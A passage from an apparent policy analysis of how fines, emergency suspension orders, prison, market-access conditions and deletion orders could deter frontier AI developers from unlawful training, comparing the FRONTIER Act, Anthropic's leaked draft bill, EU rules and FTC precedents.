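p = θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here θ is the threshold, α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. If the penalty is smaller than p, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

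Suppose the developer keeps all the revenue from a closed model (δ = 1), ε is 0.15, c is 0.01, and fine-tuning adds almost nothing. At a threshold of 0.3, the penalty must be about 0.55 for the developer to open a model with performance 1, and 2.76 for a model with performance 5. If the penalty is 0.8, the developer opens the weaker model. Raising the penalty further doesn't change how open that model is, but raising the threshold to 0.4 makes it more open. At a threshold of 0.5, the developer closes it again.

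The developer of the stronger model keeps it closed and pays the 0.8 penalty. It responds to a penalty above 2.76 but not to a higher threshold. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend scaling penalties to a model's performance, so that developers of strong models don't absorb them as a business expense. They also find that if the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

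The result is consistent with the problem with flat daily fines, but it doesn't apply directly to compute rules. The paper's game starts after the developer has built the model, so it doesn't cover the decision to train. It also assumes that an unreleased model has no value. If developers could use unreleased models internally, they would withdraw from the market at lower penalties than the formula implies, starting with their strongest models.

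### Orders to stop

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are stronger than its fines because they can apply at any stage. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. In the illustration, the developer could lose the value of internal use as well as release under such an order.

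The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, renewable for as long as new findings support it. A developer could ask for a hearing but couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Rep. Trahan's office notes that the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and lift it once the risk had passed. Without renewal, a suspension of 135 days would take up about 18% of a model's commercial life if that life is two years. In the example, that is roughly $370 million of the $2 billion, too little to have prevented training.

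The bill also addresses some ways around an order. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and covers versions that the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. To address distillation, it also covers new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, but only those developed after the developer receives the order. If the developer finished a distilled copy in February and received the order in March, the Secretary would have to name the copy separately.

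Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. If the suspended model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, continuing to sell it would earn over $90 million a day, so the fine alone wouldn't be enough to deter the company. The order is credible because the bill also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations and requires a court to issue an injunction once the government shows that somebody has broken an order or is about to.

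These orders don't punish a breach, however. A developer that trained a model without reporting it would face the ordinary fines, but the Secretary couldn't suspend the model unless it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The emergency orders would therefore do little to deter developers from breaking a reporting rule.

### The court test in Anthropic's leaked bill

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to go to court to suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft's thresholds for deaths and damage match the FRONTIER Act's, but it covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.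 The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons.

The court test is the larger difference. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that under the draft the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect when the developer receives it, and a court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

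Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but sees a reason to limit emergency powers, since a president could use them against a company he disliked. That concern is fair, but a better safeguard would be to let the order take effect at once and have a judge review it within days. If the government has to win its case first, a model could cause the harm before the court rules, and developers would consider a suspension less likely when deciding what to train.

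Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. In a reply that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company's head of federal affairs said the aim was for courts to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment. The company will also reconsider the risk thresholds, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

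Even without such a law, the US government has already forced a developer to withdraw released models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic cut off access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export-control restrictions and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that Anthropic shut out all its users to avoid the risk of breaking a rule that apparently concerned foreign users.

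The episode shows that a government can quickly stop the sale of a model that runs on its developer's servers. It doesn't show that the threat of suspension deters training, since nothing suggests that Anthropic expected the suspension when it trained the models. The FRONTIER Act would also make orders issued under it the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government couldn't then use export controls for that purpose, though it might still use them for others.

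### Prison and dissolution

Fines stop working once they exceed what a company owns, and Shavell introduces imprisonment at that point. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose prison terms for breaches of its prohibitions and its pause on advanced development. According to Sanders and Casar, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

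The threat of prison deters executives in a way that no fine can, because the company can't serve the sentence for them. It also applies when a laboratory has no revenue. The threat of dissolution adds less deterrence than it might seem to, because a company that has bet everything on one model may fail anyway if it doesn't train it.

Severe penalties can also discourage developers from admitting a breach. Under a capability ban, a developer may discover only during testing that its model has a banned capability. If reporting the result could close the company and send its managers to prison, the developer has a reason to stop testing or hide the result. A law could reduce this problem by exempting developers that report promptly, stop work and secure the weights. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention such an exemption.

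A government might also hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals, banks and government departments. A developer that expected this hesitation would take the threat less seriously when deciding what to train. Lawmakers could make the threat more believable with a rule that transfers the company's services to a new owner and keeps the illegal model out of use.

### Carrying an early breach forward

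A government can also make lawful training a condition of later use. A law that requires developers to give notice before a large training run could also bar any model trained without notice from the market. Shavell similarly notes that the state may prevent one act, such as shooting a gun, because a person has already committed another, such as brandishing it.

Refusing market access has two advantages over a fine for the missing notice. The regulator can check the records at release, even if it knew nothing about the run at the time. The loss also grows with the value of the model, so a rich company can't just pay and carry on. But it has the same weakness as a release penalty. Unless the condition also covers internal use, a developer can train in breach and keep the model in-house.

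The EU already applies a condition of this kind to copyright. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of owners to opt out of automated data collection. Recital 106 says the duty applies wherever the training took place. A company that trains a model in the United States and sells it in Europe therefore can't avoid the duty by relying on American law.

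The duty only requires a policy. It doesn't turn every copy made in an American data centre into a breach of European copyright, and the statement about foreign training is in a recital, not an article. Even so, the method would suit a compute rule better than a copyright rule, because a regulator could ask for one total and the records behind it instead of tracing the ownership of billions of documents.

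The larger the market, the more a condition like this can influence training. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the $2 billion release value in the illustration, losing access to that market costs the developer $400 million. The developer will comply with any condition that costs less than that, which should include notices, records and most safety tests. It won't abandon the model, because sales elsewhere are still worth $1.6 billion.

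The EU can also act after a model is on the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that doesn't comply. If the fine is smaller than the profit from keeping the model on sale, the provider might prefer to pay, so repeated fines would matter more than the first one.

### Orders to delete a model

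The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has gone further and made companies destroy models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition, required the company to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required it to destroy algorithms built on data that the FTC said the company had collected from children without their parents' consent.

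In both cases, the breach came before or during training, and the sanction took away the finished product. If the FTC had only ordered the companies to delete the data, they could have kept the models trained on it. A similar order for a run above a compute cap would be easier to justify, because the entire run would be illegal and nobody would have to work out which data had affected the model.

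Deletion deters training only if it is likely and quick. In the illustration, even a developer certain to lose its model halfway through its commercial life would earn $1 billion from it, twice the cost of training. A regulator could add a penalty equal to the earnings so far. Neither FTC case tested whether the government would destroy a model worth billions of dollars, and officials might be tempted to keep it for their own use.

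The company would also have to delete models derived from the illegal one. Otherwise it could train a new model on the illegal model's output and keep the new one after deleting the original. A deletion law could usefully start from the FRONTIER Act's language on derived models, but it should also cover models that the company trained before it received the deletion order.

### Open weights and developers abroad

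Once a developer publishes a model's weights, later sanctions fall mainly on the developer, with little effect on the model. The table compares the designs on this point, on whether a developer would take the sanction seriously before training, and on how well the sanction works abroad.

| Design | Credibility before training | Published weights | Developers and users abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act fines | Likely but small | The developer pays; copies stay in use | Hard to collect from a firm without American assets |
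| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Strong, but only if the developer foresees an imminent catastrophe | Unrelated people who downloaded the model aren't bound | Depend on business or assets in the US |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Weaker, since a judge must agree first | Same problem with existing copies | Same dependence on US jurisdiction |
| S. 2938 | A predictable minimum fine, small for large firms | A fine can follow unlawful publication, but can't undo it | Limited to firms that US courts can reach |
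| EU fines and withdrawal | Good for firms with large European sales | Withdrawal can't remove private copies | A model withdrawn in the EU can stay on sale elsewhere |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Severe, but governments may hesitate to use it | The ban on possession that Reason describes would cover people with copies, who are hard to find | Prison requires an arrest or extradition |
| Refusing market access | Good, if training records are reliable | Can keep the model out of businesses, not off private computers | Works on foreign firms in proportion to their local sales |
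| Deletion | Doubtful for a very valuable model | Misses every copy outside the company | Requires a cooperative foreign court |

An open release also makes suspension a weaker financial threat. A company that sells access loses income every day its model is offline, but one that has published the weights may already have gained what it wanted, such as publicity or customers for its cloud service. The government would need to set the penalty before publication and base it on the harm that copies might do, because it can't count on taking away future sales.

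The largest penalty a government can collect from a foreign developer is roughly what the developer would lose by leaving the market. If a company expects to earn $300 million in future profit from European customers, a fine of $2 billion will probably make it leave rather than pay. The EU would then lose access to the model and most of its influence over how the company trains the next one. A fine small enough that the company would rather pay it than leave could change its behaviour more.

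A government could collect the penalty in advance by requiring a developer to deposit money before a large training run and returning it once the developer had filed its reports and passed inspections of its internal use. The developer would have to weigh the loss before training, and the government wouldn't need to pursue the developer's assets later. In the illustration, a deposit of $1.5 billion would be enough if a developer that broke the rules were certain to lose it, though it would also keep smaller companies out. The government would still need to learn about the run before it began, since a developer training in secret wouldn't pay the deposit.
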